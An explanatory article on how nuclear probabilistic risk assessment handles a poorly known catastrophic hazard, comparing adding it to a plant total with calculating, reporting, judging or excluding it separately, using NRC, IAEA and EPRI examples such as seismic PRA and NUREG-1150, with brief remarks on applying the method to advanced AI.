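# Assessing high-uncertainty catastrophic hazards: a separate track or one common quantitative risk assessment

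## What does it mean to assess a hazard separately?

Quantitative risk assessment estimates how often a technology will cause serious accidents and how much harm they will do. Nuclear engineers have developed it furthest. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the approach to a 1967 proposal by F. R. Farmer. Farmer wanted analysts to estimate the likelihood of a wide range of accidents instead of first sorting them into "credible" and "incredible" ones. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did this in the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants. A PRA breaks accidents into sequences of events and estimates how often each occurs and what harm follows. Many countries now require one for operating reactors, and researchers have begun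 to adapt the method to advanced AI.

The method is awkward to apply when one hazard is much harder to estimate than the others. Suppose a safety team has good figures for equipment failures and fires, but nobody can do more than guess at the risk from a saboteur or a dangerous ability in a new AI model. The team can add the guess to its other figures and compare the total with a limit. This gives a single number to test, but part of that number is guesswork. Or the team can assess the hazard separately, which keeps the guess out of the other figures. Someone must then decide some other way whether the hazard is tolerable, and there is a real chance that nobody will make that decision.

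### Hazard, risk and the three questions

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and the risk it poses also depends on the safeguards against it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it but a far greater risk to someone in a rowboat than to a passenger on a liner. Safeguards can reduce a risk but never eliminate it.

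To describe a risk, on their account, an analyst answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what follows? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. The analyst attaches a probability *p* and a consequence *x* to it, and the risk is the complete list of these triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading to define risk more briefly as probability times consequence, as many people do. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 10,000 people and a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of killing one person both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, yet few people would regard them as the same problem. The NRC uses the triplet, though Siu and colleagues concede that the product remains common, even in some NRC documents, because it is easy to compare with a numerical goal.

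A common assessment is one analysis that expresses all hazards in the same quantity and combines them. It involves the same trade-off, because it has to discard some of the list. Reactor studies often do this by fixing the consequence. They count every accident that damages the reactor core, whatever its cause, and add up the frequencies.

### From an initiating event to an accident frequency

Most accidents of this severity have never happened at the plant being assessed, so analysts have to calculate their frequency from the events that could lead to them. They begin with an initiating event, a disturbance that the plant must respond to. An event tree then branches at each system or human action the response depends on, with one branch for success and one for failure. Analysts usually get the probability of failure at a branch from a second diagram, the fault tree, which traces a system's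 failure back to the component faults that could cause it.

Suppose the initiating event is the loss of electrical power from outside the plant. Siu and colleagues use a frequency of 0.05 per year as an example, or once in 20 years on average, though not at regular intervals. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. The event tree has two branching points:

1. Do the emergency diesel generators start?
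2. If they do not, does the crew restore power before the core overheats?

Only the path with two failures ends in core damage.

The fault tree for the generators has "no emergency power" at the top. The plant has two generators, and each fails to start 2 times in 100. Both fail independently with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, could also disable the pair at once, say with probability 0.0006. Since either route is enough, the analyst adds them and gets 0.001. If the crew then fails to restore power in time on one occasion in ten, the sequence has a frequency of

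0.05 per year × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year,

or 5 in a million. Had the analyst forgotten the shared fault, the answer would have been 2 in a million. The one-in-ten figure also has to fit the circumstances. It is the crew's chance of failing when the generators are already dead, perhaps in the storm that brought down the power lines, and not its chance on an ordinary day.

A full PRA repeats this for thousands or even millions of sequences. According to the NRC's public explainer, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core add up to the core damage frequency, the estimated number of such accidents per reactor per year. In the US studies that Siu and colleagues reviewed, this frequency ranged across plants from about 4 in a million to 100 in a million.

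### Kinds of uncertainty

Even with a perfect model of the generators, the crew could not know whether they will start tonight. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty, meaning chance variation in whether and when an event happens. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the true frequency or the right model. Siu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pump. The number of times it will fail in the next hundred attempts is a matter of chance, while its underlying failure rate is a fixed quantity that nobody knows exactly but that more data will help estimate. Where to draw the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is partly the modeller's choice, so Siu and colleagues want analysts to state it.

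Kaplan and Garrick use a different word for each kind. "Frequency" is how often something would happen in repeated trials, and "probability" is a degree of belief. An analyst who is unsure of a frequency should therefore report a curve showing how belief is spread over the possible values. Two summaries of this curve, the median and the mean, matter a great deal in practice. The true frequency is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

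Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities to put into it. Competent people draw different probability curves and have no agreed way to choose between them, which is a different problem from having one very wide curve. In *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes a milder problem, model uncertainty, which arises when several modelling approaches could represent some aspect of the plant and none is clearly more correct. The uncertainty ranges from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) typically leave this out, according to the IAEA, so a published range can be narrow even when the model behind it is seriously disputed.

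Kaplan and Garrick would apply probability even to a deeply uncertain hazard. They hold that probability is needed precisely when data are scarce, and that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same figure. They even include scenarios that nobody has thought of. The analyst adds an "other" row to the list of scenarios and estimates its frequency from the one thing known about it, that nothing of the kind has happened yet.

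The argument is stronger than it first looks, because following it means putting a vague worry into a form that people can examine. But analysts can be expected to agree only if they share all their background knowledge as well as the data. A hundred years without an event is good evidence against a frequency of one in ten per year, while it barely helps analysts choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Their estimates in that range will mostly reflect what they already believed.

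This is also why an event's rarity is a poor guide to how well anyone knows its frequency. When Siu and colleagues made their estimate, US light water reactors, the country's standard commercial type, had had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years of operation. From that record alone, they estimated the frequency at about 3 in 10,000 per year, with a 90 per cent range from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000, an 80-fold spread. They also treated every plant as identical, although plants differ.

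A model can do better because a plant's components fail far more often than the plant as a whole. Across an industry, generators and pumps fail to start often enough for engineers to count the failures, and the components are similar enough that counts from one plant can be applied to another. Engineers can therefore estimate the frequency of a rare accident reasonably well with hardly any accidents on record. The estimate still depends on the structure of the model, since component counts cannot show that an accident sequence is missing, and the accidents are too rare for anyone to check the final figure against experience.

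Some hazards have neither an accident record nor parts with records of their own. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) place advanced AI close to this extreme. Historical data are lacking, and developers fit a model to data rather than assemble it from components that they designed and can interpret one by one. Nobody has failure counts for a model's internal parts like those a plant has for its generators.

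### Four arrangements that people call "separate"

Faced with such a hazard, a programme may announce that it will assess it separately. The word covers at least four different arrangements.

A hazard that is calculated separately has its own model, but the assessment is still a common one because the result goes into the total. The IAEA describes plants that build and solve one model for internal equipment failures, another for fires and another for earthquakes, and then sum the three core damage frequencies. The reasons are often practical. Earthquake calculations need methods that some PRA software cannot perform, and a single combined model takes a long time to run.

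Separate reporting gives a hazard its own figure, shown next to the total for other hazards but not added to it. The Canadian contribution to the IAEA volume describes the dilemma this creates for a regulator. A regulator that sees only individual risks cannot properly judge what they imply for the plant as a whole, but one that sees only the total does not know what to fix.

Under a separate criterion, a plant has to pass a prescribed test, and no one needs a probability to judge whether it has passed. Since 1988, an NRC rule has required each US nuclear plant to keep its core cool for a specified time during a station blackout, the complete loss of alternating-current power to its main electrical systems. The required time varies by plant and depends partly on how often the site is expected to lose outside power, so likelihood has some influence on how hard the test is. Once the time is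 set, the operator has to show that the plant can last that long, but doesn't have to show that blackouts are rare. Siu and colleagues note that findings from probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) prompted the rule. PRAs also include blackouts in their risk totals, so a hazard can be counted in a total and still be subject to a separate criterion.

A hazard can also be excluded, which means that nobody assesses it and it counts as zero. Major early reactor studies looked at plants running at full power and left out accidents during shutdown. Around 1990 a French study found that the core damage frequency during low-power and shutdown operation could, under some conditions, be comparable to that at full power. The NRC then commissioned shutdown studies of two plants. Screening also leaves a hazard out of the total, but only after analysts have taken a rough look at it and judged it too small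 to matter.

| Arrangement | Does anyone estimate a frequency? | Does it enter the total? | How does anyone judge the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calculation | Yes, in its own model | Yes | By comparing the total with the limit |
| Separate reporting | Yes | No | By weighing the figure beside the total |
| Separate criterion | Passing the test does not require one | Passing the test does not require it to | By checking whether the plant passes a prescribed test |
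| Exclusion | No | No, so it counts as zero | Nobody does |

Much of the argument about separate assessment comes from using one word for all four meanings. Take loss of control, where AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. A specialist who wants it "assessed separately" may only mean that it needs its own model and experts, but a critic hears a plan to leave the worst outcome out of the total. The critic's objection, that the programme is treating the hazard as zero, is decisive against exclusion. It applies to separate reporting only if decision-makers look at the total and ignore the figure beside it, and it does not apply to separate calculation. The opposite objection, that a guess is contaminating good numbers, does apply to separate calculation, because the guess ends up in the sum however carefully someone modelled it.

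A programme also does not have to use a single arrangement for everything. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet regardless of probability.

### A plant with one poorly known hazard

Suppose a plant has two well-studied hazards. Equipment failures cause a severe accident with a mean frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year, and fires cause one with a mean frequency of 3 in 100,000 per year. The regulator's acceptance limit is 1 in 10,000 per year. The plant also has a third hazard, which specialists know very little about. Their best guess is 1 in a million per year, but most of them would not be very surprised to learn that it was badly wrong.

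With separate calculation, the third hazard gets its own model, and the result is then included with the other two in the comparison with the limit. With separate reporting, its figure appears on a separate line. A separate criterion would require the plant to survive a prescribed version of the event, and with exclusion the regulator would consider only equipment failures and fires. The best guess for the third hazard is a median and can't be compared directly with the means given for the other two, so its small size doesn't show that the choice hardly matters.

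## What happens when a poorly known hazard is added to a total?

To add the third hazard to the example plant's total, analysts must first convert the specialists' median of 1 in a million per year into a mean. The difference between the two depends on how uncertain the specialists are, and for a very uncertain hazard it can be large enough to change whether the plant passes.

### Why frequencies add

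Risk aggregation combines results for different hazards into one picture of risk. The IAEA bases its mathematics for this on three assumptions. The first is that events that happen over time, such as losses of outside power, follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur at random at a constant average rate, regardless of what happened before. The second is that failures on demand, such as a generator that doesn't start, behave like tosses of a biased coin. The third is that accident scenarios are independent, so one doesn't change the probability of another.

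If events have a frequency λ, the probability of exactly *n* of them in *t* years is

P(n) = (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

If severe accidents happen at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is below about 0.1. The example plant's two well-studied hazards have a combined frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year. Over 40 years, λt is 0.002, so the chance of a severe accident from these hazards is about 1 in 500.

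Suppose events form a Poisson process with frequency λ, and only a fraction φ of them lead further, as when the generators fail in one power loss out of a thousand. The events that lead further also form a Poisson process, with frequency λφ, so analysts can multiply along a path of an event tree. If several independent processes can each cause the same accident, the accident's frequency is the sum of theirs. The sum counts nothing twice because the chance of two causes striking at the same instant is negligible. The IAEA acknowledges that independence is an idealisation, since a real major accident would change how the whole industry operates.

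Analysts often express uncertainty about a frequency with a lognormal curve, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. They describe its width by the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. When the frequencies of several hazards are added, the mean of the total equals the sum of the individual means, whatever the shapes of the curves and even if a mistake about one hazard would imply a mistake about another. The median of the total generally does not equal the sum of the medians.

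Using single best figures causes more error when multiplying probabilities than when adding them. In the earlier example, the chance of both generators failing independently was 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Both figures come from the same data, so if one is wrong, the other is wrong in the same way. A true rate of 0.04 would raise the product by 0.0012, while a true rate of 0.01 would lower it by only 0.0003. The mean of the product is therefore higher than the product of the means, and with an error factor of 3 it is about 0.0006. The IAEA warns that the result of a calculation with single best figures can be too low for this reason.

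Analysts usually use random sampling to get a full curve for the total. A computer draws one value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. In each repetition, inputs based on the same data must get the same draw.

Sampling normally covers only uncertainty about input values, so the curve leaves out uncertainty about which model is right and whether it is complete. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), an NRC guide, treats completeness uncertainty as a further kind of epistemic uncertainty. Analysts tend to handle rival models by rerunning the calculation under other assumptions, but they leave the results out of the figure they compare with the limit. Most of the uncertainty about the third hazard concerns the model and its completeness, and an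 analyst who wants to include it in the total has to widen the curve by judgement.

### One best guess, two verdicts

For a lognormal curve, the mean follows from the median and the error factor:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. In the table below, all frequencies are per million per year, and the limit is 100. The third hazard's median stays at 1, and only its error factor changes.

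| Error factor | Mean of the third hazard | Plant total | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 51 | 63rd |
| 10 | 2.7 | 53 | 76th |
| 30 | 8.5 | 58 | 85th |
| 100 | 50 | 100.3 | 92nd |
| 300 | 410 | 460 | 96th |

With an error factor of 10, the third hazard adds little to the total. With an error factor of 100, its mean is 50 times the best guess, and the total slightly exceeds the limit. The total rises only because the specialists are less certain about the hazard, without any new evidence that it is worse.

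If the other two frequencies are treated as exact, the specialists in the fourth row are about 92 per cent confident that the plant meets the limit, yet it still fails. The IAEA acknowledges that a mean can lie at a very high percentile, but finds it useful because it is a single number that reflects the whole curve and, under certain conditions, is the theoretically correct basis for a decision. A good practical argument for the mean is that, unlike the median, it accounts for hazards that turn out far worse than the best guess. Across many plants, each with its own hazard of this kind, a few would turn out that way and cause most of the accidents.

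With an error factor of 100, about two thirds of the mean comes from the top 1 per cent of the curve, where the frequency is above 1 in 1,500 per year. Few specialists who give a best guess of 1 in a million have a considered view about frequencies that high. They, or their analyst, chose a lognormal curve and accepted its tail. If they are certain that the frequency can't exceed 1 in 1,000 per year, cutting the curve off there removes only its top 0.7 per cent, but the mean drops from 50 to 19 in a million and the plant passes comfortably with a total of 69. Sampling is also unreliable here, because even 10,000 random draws would leave the estimated mean with a standard error of about half its value.

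An accident-free record is more useful for testing whether a frequency is as high as 1 in 1,000 per year than for choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If a frequency of 1 in 1,000 applied to every plant in a fleet, 4,000 plant-years would bring four events on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 per cent. A programme with such a record, and good reason to think that its plants share the hazard, can justify cutting off the high end of the curve. A new technology has no such record, so the verdict depends on a part of the curve that nobody can check.

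### When the total looks better known than its parts

Adding a poorly known hazard can leave the total almost unchanged if the hazard's mean is small. In the IAEA's example, adding 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 still gives 1 in 10,000 for practical purposes, however uncertain the smaller figure is.

At the example plant, an error factor of 10 means the third hazard's 90 per cent range runs from 0.1 to 10 in a million, a hundredfold spread. If the other two hazards together are fixed at 50 in a million, the total runs only from 50.1 to 60. Anyone who saw only the total would think engineers knew the plant's risk to within about 20 per cent.

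Whether adding a hazard raises or lowers the uncertainty depends on the measure of spread. In one of the IAEA's illustrations, the total has a larger standard deviation than any of the hazards in it but a smaller error factor. Adding a hazard increases the absolute uncertainty, but it increases the total proportionally more, so the relative uncertainty falls. A total with low relative uncertainty is appropriate for judging whether the plant meets its limit, provided that the third hazard's curve fairly represents its uncertainty, but it doesn't help in deciding which hazard deserves more research.

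A large, poorly known hazard also hides better-known contributions to the total. Some new reactor designs have core damage frequencies of around 1 in 10 million per year, and earthquakes may account for most of that. The curve for the total then looks almost the same as the curve for earthquakes, and it no longer shows what engineers know about the pumps and the operators.

### Adding pessimistic figures to realistic ones

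The figures so far have all been realistic estimates. Real totals often combine such estimates with bounding analyses, which are deliberately pessimistic calculations meant to show that the true value is no worse. The IAEA calls this mix of different levels of realism and maturity "heterogeneity". In *Practical Risk-Informed Decision Making Aspects for Mid-Managers*, Ferrante (2026) of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation for the electricity industry, attributes this to the uneven development of the models. Plants have enough experience of ordinary equipment failures to calibrate models of them, whereas the uncertainty about external events can overwhelm the results. Saunders and Burns, in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, also identify limited data and methods as possible sources of pessimistic bias in fire models.

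Adding a bound does no harm if the total still meets the limit, because the true total can only be lower. It does harm when people use the same total to rank hazards or components. The IAEA describes a component that accounts for 10 per cent of a plant's earthquake risk and 40 per cent of its risk from internal events, mainly equipment failures and operator errors. Earthquakes make up 80 per cent of the total, so the component's overall share is

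0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16

Suppose the earthquake figure is an upper bound that is ten times too high. With a realistic figure, earthquakes would make up 29 per cent of a much smaller total, and the component's share would be 31 per cent. The pessimistic figure has therefore halved the apparent importance of a component that the plant could have improved.

Pessimistic assumptions can make a change look safer than it is. A simple bounding analysis of fire assumes that any fire in an area destroys all the equipment there. If the operator proposes to take a pump in that area out of service, the calculated fire risk does not rise, because the model already counts the pump as lost in any fire there. A realistic model, in which the pump survives some fires, would show an increase.

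Canada's regulator tells analysts that simply adding the risks from different hazards may not be appropriate. If the total exceeds a safety goal, the regulator wants them to investigate the pessimistic bias in the individual hazard estimates before drawing conclusions.

### The EPRI framework at two plants

EPRI published a framework for such cases in 2015. Analysts first identify the decision the PRA will support and the figure that matters for it. They then break the total down by hazard, judge how realistic each part is, and refine the parts that could change the decision. Finally, they document the important uncertainties. In Ferrante's summary, the comparison with a guideline can end in a pass, a failure or an indeterminate result. The result is indeterminate when analysts know their figures are pessimistic but have no method good enough to show that the plant passes.

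An owners' group for pressurised water reactors tried the framework at two US plants, and the IAEA volume includes a summary. The first plant had these results, in events per million years:

| Hazard | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fires | 54.7 | 5.9 |
| Internal events | 17.8 | 1.0 |
| Earthquakes | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Internal floods | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 81.3 | 14.1 |
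| US regulatory threshold | 100 | 10 |

A large early release is a big escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to get away. The plant had no model of how often earthquakes would cause one, so the analysts assumed that every earthquake that damages the core does. For the other hazards, about one in eleven core-damage events leads to such a release. This assumption alone makes earthquakes the largest contributor to releases and takes the plant over the threshold. Without earthquakes, the total would be just under 7. The true proportion could well be higher for earthquakes than for fires, since shaking may also damage the containment building, but the figure of 7.3 is not evidence of this. A US plant over the threshold can still apply for a change, but the application is harder to defend. The pilot concluded that an overly pessimistic release estimate for an external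 hazard could lead to an overly restrictive decision.

In another test at the plant, however, the analysts saw no sign that adding the hazards had distorted the decision. They assessed a cooling valve that had failed to open fully because of corrosion. The fault added about 60 in a million to the probability of core damage, and fires accounted for 58 of that. A fault that adds more than 10 in a million falls into a more serious regulatory category. The analysts reviewed the pessimistic assumptions in the fire model and found that the easy corrections would probably not change the category. Better fire modelling might have changed it, but at considerable expense.

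At the second plant, the analysts listed the operator actions that matter most. They scored each action by how many times higher the core damage frequency would be if operators always failed at it, and listed those that scored above 2. Refilling a water tank after a steam generator tube bursts scored 4.1 for internal events. It made no difference to the core damage frequency from other hazards, which was 78 per cent of the total, so its combined score was 1.7, too low for the list. The analysts noticed this and added a second rule to include any action that scores above 4 for a single hazard.

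These repairs are sensible, but they all require someone to examine the individual hazards that make up the total. The pilot's final tables made this easier by rating each hazard's model as realistic or conservative and its uncertainty as low, moderate or high. At the second plant, for instance, the earthquake model was realistic but highly uncertain, while the fire model was conservative and moderately uncertain, a difference that a single wide range could not have shown.

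### Earthquakes that start fires

Addition also assumes that the hazards do not interact. In *A Critical Look at the Need for Performing Multi-Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Aras and Diaconeasa (2021) distinguish two kinds of interaction. One hazard may cause another, as when an earthquake sets off a landslide, or two may share a source, as when a hurricane brings high winds and a storm surge.

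Separate models can easily leave out such combinations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an earthquake strong enough to matter occurs once in 10,000 years and starts a fire one time in ten. The plant's fire model gives the sprinklers a 1 in 100 chance of failing, but an earthquake may break the pipes, and then the chance is more like 1 in 2. The frequency of an earthquake followed by an uncontrolled fire is

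0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.000005 per year,

or 5 in a million. With the ordinary sprinkler figure it would be 0.1 in a million. The earthquake team may have modelled only shaking, and the fire team only fires in an undamaged plant, in which case the sequence is in neither model and adding the two results will not reveal it. The IAEA therefore wants analysts either to add a term for earthquake-induced fires or to show that they can safely leave it out.

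Analysts can also count the same accident twice. A model of internal events often includes power losses caused by bad weather, which the model for high winds may include again. If a plant has one model for wind, another for heavy rain and a third for both together, the first two should exclude events with both. The boundaries between hazards can also be unclear. An earthquake that shakes the plant and breaks a nearby dam belongs in the earthquake model, while one that breaks a distant dam belongs with external floods, and the IAEA says that analysts cannot yet determine how far away a dam must be to count as distant. Engineers outside the nuclear industry face the same difficulty. *A Risk Aggregation Approach to Support Risk Assessment* (Barker, Groom and Hogan, 2025), a paper on naval vessels, uses one approach for dependent risks and others for independent ones.

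For a poorly known hazard, interactions may be most of the problem. The specialists' estimate of 1 in a million might be for the hazard acting alone on a healthy plant. If the estimate leaves out a link to fires, widening its error factor would not make up for the omission.

### One model or several

The IAEA prefers a single integrated model when computing power allows it. If engineers revise a pump's failure rate in an integrated model, the change applies to every hazard. With separate models, someone may have to enter the change in each one by hand and can make a mistake. The computer can also use the same sampled value for a component wherever it appears, and it can rank components across all hazards directly. Analysts can represent interactions in an integrated model too, but only those they have identified.

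A single combined model is expensive to build and maintain. To get an answer in reasonable time, analysts may have to prune the model or discard sequences below a fairly high cut-off frequency, which is a problem if the model was meant to be complete. The IAEA accepts that separate models can give an adequate total and that the resulting errors in the uncertainty range are usually not serious. It also does not want every hazard modelled to the same standard, since extra detail about a minor hazard may provide no new insight.

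A bounding analysis is the usual way to save money. However, Ferrante (2026), in *History of RIDM in the United States, Challenges and Solutions*, points out that bounding the effect of a proposed change can cost as much as the full PRA if the change affects many systems and hazards. Under US guidance, a qualitative argument about a missing hazard may be enough if the modelled hazards leave a plant far below the guideline. Close to the guideline, the argument has to be convincing and may require more analysis. The example plant uses half of its limit before the third hazard is added. That hazard fits easily within the remaining half if its error factor is 10 but uses it up if the error factor is 100, so the operator has to estimate how uncertain the specialists are before judging the margin.

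## How do reactor risk studies treat earthquakes and other rare events?

Earthquakes are much like the example plant's third hazard. Engineers can test how much shaking a pump or an electrical cabinet can withstand, but the strongest earthquakes that could hit a plant in the eastern United States are so rare that a few centuries of records give little idea how often they occur. Reactor analysts group earthquakes with floods, high winds and aircraft crashes as external events. By tradition, they also count fires inside the plant as external and the loss of outside power as internal. Over the past 50 years, analysts and regulators have at various times added the risk from external events to the total risk, reported it alongside the total, judged it by a separate criterion and left it out.

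### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis committee

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975 put the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen and his team based this on detailed event trees and fault trees for two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They put much less effort into external events. For earthquakes, they combined a rough estimate of how often strong shaking occurs with a general judgement of how well plants built to the design rules would survive it. They concluded that external events added little to the risk, so the 1 in 20,000 figure is in effect an estimate for internal events.

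In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the NRC. The group liked the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure the study greatly understated their error bounds. It also doubted that Rasmussen's team had shown earthquakes and fires to be negligible. One danger of simplified methods is that readers can mistake a small number with a narrow range, produced by a short calculation, for a small risk that people understand well.

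In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) recounts that the criticism made the agency's staff much more hesitant about using PRA. The Three Mile Island accident came two months after the withdrawal, and both major investigations of it recommended more PRA. Utilities then commissioned detailed studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants, and this time earthquakes were among the main contributors to risk.

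### From shaking to core damage

A seismic PRA starts with a hazard curve, which gives the yearly frequency of shaking stronger than any given level at the site. Analysts usually measure shaking as peak ground acceleration, in units of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. For each important component they draw a fragility curve, usually a lognormal one:

P(failure at acceleration a) = Φ( ln(a/A) / β )

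Here A is the acceleration at which the component has an even chance of failing, β is the width of the curve, and Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. A tank with A = 1.0 g and β = 0.4 has about a 1 per cent chance of failing at 0.4 g and a 10 per cent chance at 0.6 g.

The analyst runs these probabilities through the plant's event trees to find the chance of core damage at each level of shaking. The analyst then multiplies each chance by the frequency of earthquakes of that strength and adds up the results to get the seismic core damage frequency. The numbers below are invented.

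| Peak ground acceleration | Earthquakes per million years | Chance of core damage | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 g | 40 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 g | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Above 0.8 g | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 553 | | 10.5 |

About three quarters of the total comes from earthquakes estimated to happen once in 77,000 years. If they are ten times as frequent, the total rises to 82.5. Testing pumps and tanks would not reveal the error.

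### Two hazard curves and two answers

The NRC's 1990 report, usually called NUREG-1150, covered five plants but analysed earthquakes and fires at only two of them, Surry and Peach Bottom again. Two teams had recently drawn hazard curves for reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains. One worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory under contract to the NRC, and the other worked for EPRI. Both relied on panels of experts to interpret the sparse data. The NRC considered the two sets of curves equally valid, so it neither chose between them nor averaged them. It carried both through the analysis and printed two results. In events per million reactor-years, they were:

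| Cause of core damage | Surry, median | Surry, mean | Peach Bottom, median | Peach Bottom, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 23 | 40 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Fires | 8.3 | 11 | 12 | 20 |
| Earthquakes, Livermore curves | 15 | 116 | 4.4 | 77 |
| Earthquakes, EPRI curves | 6.1 | 25 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

By mean frequency, earthquakes are the largest cause of core damage at both plants with the Livermore curves, but they come behind internal events with the EPRI curves. The median frequencies from the two sets of curves differ by a factor of about 2.5 at Surry and 6 at Peach Bottom, while the means differ by about 5 and 25. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much probability to assign to very high frequencies. The NRC did not base its conclusions on means alone.

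Adding the means gives Surry a total of 167 in a million with the Livermore curves and 76 with the EPRI curves. Peach Bottom's totals are 102 and 28. Both plants would therefore exceed today's US threshold of 100 with the Livermore curves and fall below it with the EPRI curves. Averaging the two seismic results, rather than reporting them separately, would have produced a single verdict for each plant but hidden that the verdict depended on a dispute among seismologists. The NRC staff's mean seismic estimates for Millstone 3 in Connecticut had also varied with the hazard curves, from 6 to 100 in a million.

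NUREG-1150 also published only part of its earthquake analysis. For internal events and fires, it reported core damage and the resulting doses, early deaths and cancers outside the plant. For earthquakes, it reported core damage and the performance of the containment building but no offsite consequences. The NRC prefers to express its safety goals as ratios, such as a risk of early death from reactor accidents no greater than one thousandth of the risk from other accidents, and it wanted to compare the harm from the reactor with the harm from the earthquake itself before publishing either. But an earthquake strong enough to wreck either reactor would also destroy older houses, commercial buildings and perhaps dams across a wide region, and experts had no agreed method for estimating those losses.

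The summary report's figures for public risk exclude earthquakes, so a reader who takes them as totals is counting earthquake risk as zero. The contractors' specialist reports did include seismic risk results as sensitivity analyses, with a warning to use them only in the context of the earthquake's effects on society as a whole.

The analysts used bounding analyses for tornadoes, external floods, aircraft crashes and fragments from a broken turbine. If the bound on an event's frequency was below about 1 in a million per year, they dropped the event. Elsewhere in the report, the NRC advised caution about any core damage frequency below 10 in a million per year, because of events that nobody had considered. The EPRI-based figure for Peach Bottom, 3.1 in a million, is too low to take literally by that standard.

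### How seismologists combine their disagreements

Much of the gap between the two sets of curves came from how the teams handled their experts. Livermore gave its experts equal weight, and one of its five ground-motion experts favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the other experts' models did. For example, if four experts put the frequency of a damaging earthquake at 1 in 100,000 per year and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the average is 21 in 100,000, and the fifth expert accounts for 96 per cent of it. Livermore later questioned its experts again, and its estimates came down towards EPRI's. The NRC published Livermore's old and new curves alongside EPRI's.

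Equal weighting was normal practice. NUREG-1150 used seven expert panels of its own on questions such as the strength of containment buildings. Analysts trained the panel members in estimating probabilities, let them discuss their methods, and then questioned them one at a time to avoid pressure to conform. They gave the answers equal weight because many studies had found this simple method performed best.

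The NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better procedure for assessing earthquake hazards, and it reported in 1997. Its main innovation was to separate the role of proponent, who defends a particular model, from that of evaluator, who must weigh all the models and construct a distribution that covers the full range of technically defensible views. The distribution can include an extreme model, but only with a weight that someone has justified after hearing the objections to that model.

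The guidelines describe four levels of study, with more people and more interaction at the higher levels. A Level 3 study holds workshops on the data, on the competing models and on preliminary results. In the workshop on preliminary results, the evaluators see which choices affect the answer before they settle on weights. A review panel follows the work from the start. The evaluators set out their choices in a logic tree, with a weight on each branch. Each path through the tree gives one hazard curve, and the weighted average of these curves is the mean hazard curve used in the PRA. The NRC lists NGA-East, a recent model of ground motion in central and eastern North America, as a Level 3 study.

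The SSHAC process is a practical way to handle deep uncertainty. It makes a second team more likely to arrive at roughly the same hazard curve, and it records why each model got its weight. But it cannot extend the earthquake record, and the weights are still judgements, so anything the experts all overlook will be missing from the curve too.

### Finding a plant's margin without a frequency

In 1991 the NRC asked US plants to look for vulnerabilities to external events, in a programme called the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE). The programme was separate from the examination of internal events the agency had requested in 1988. For earthquakes, plants could do either a seismic PRA or a seismic margin assessment, and most chose the margin assessment.

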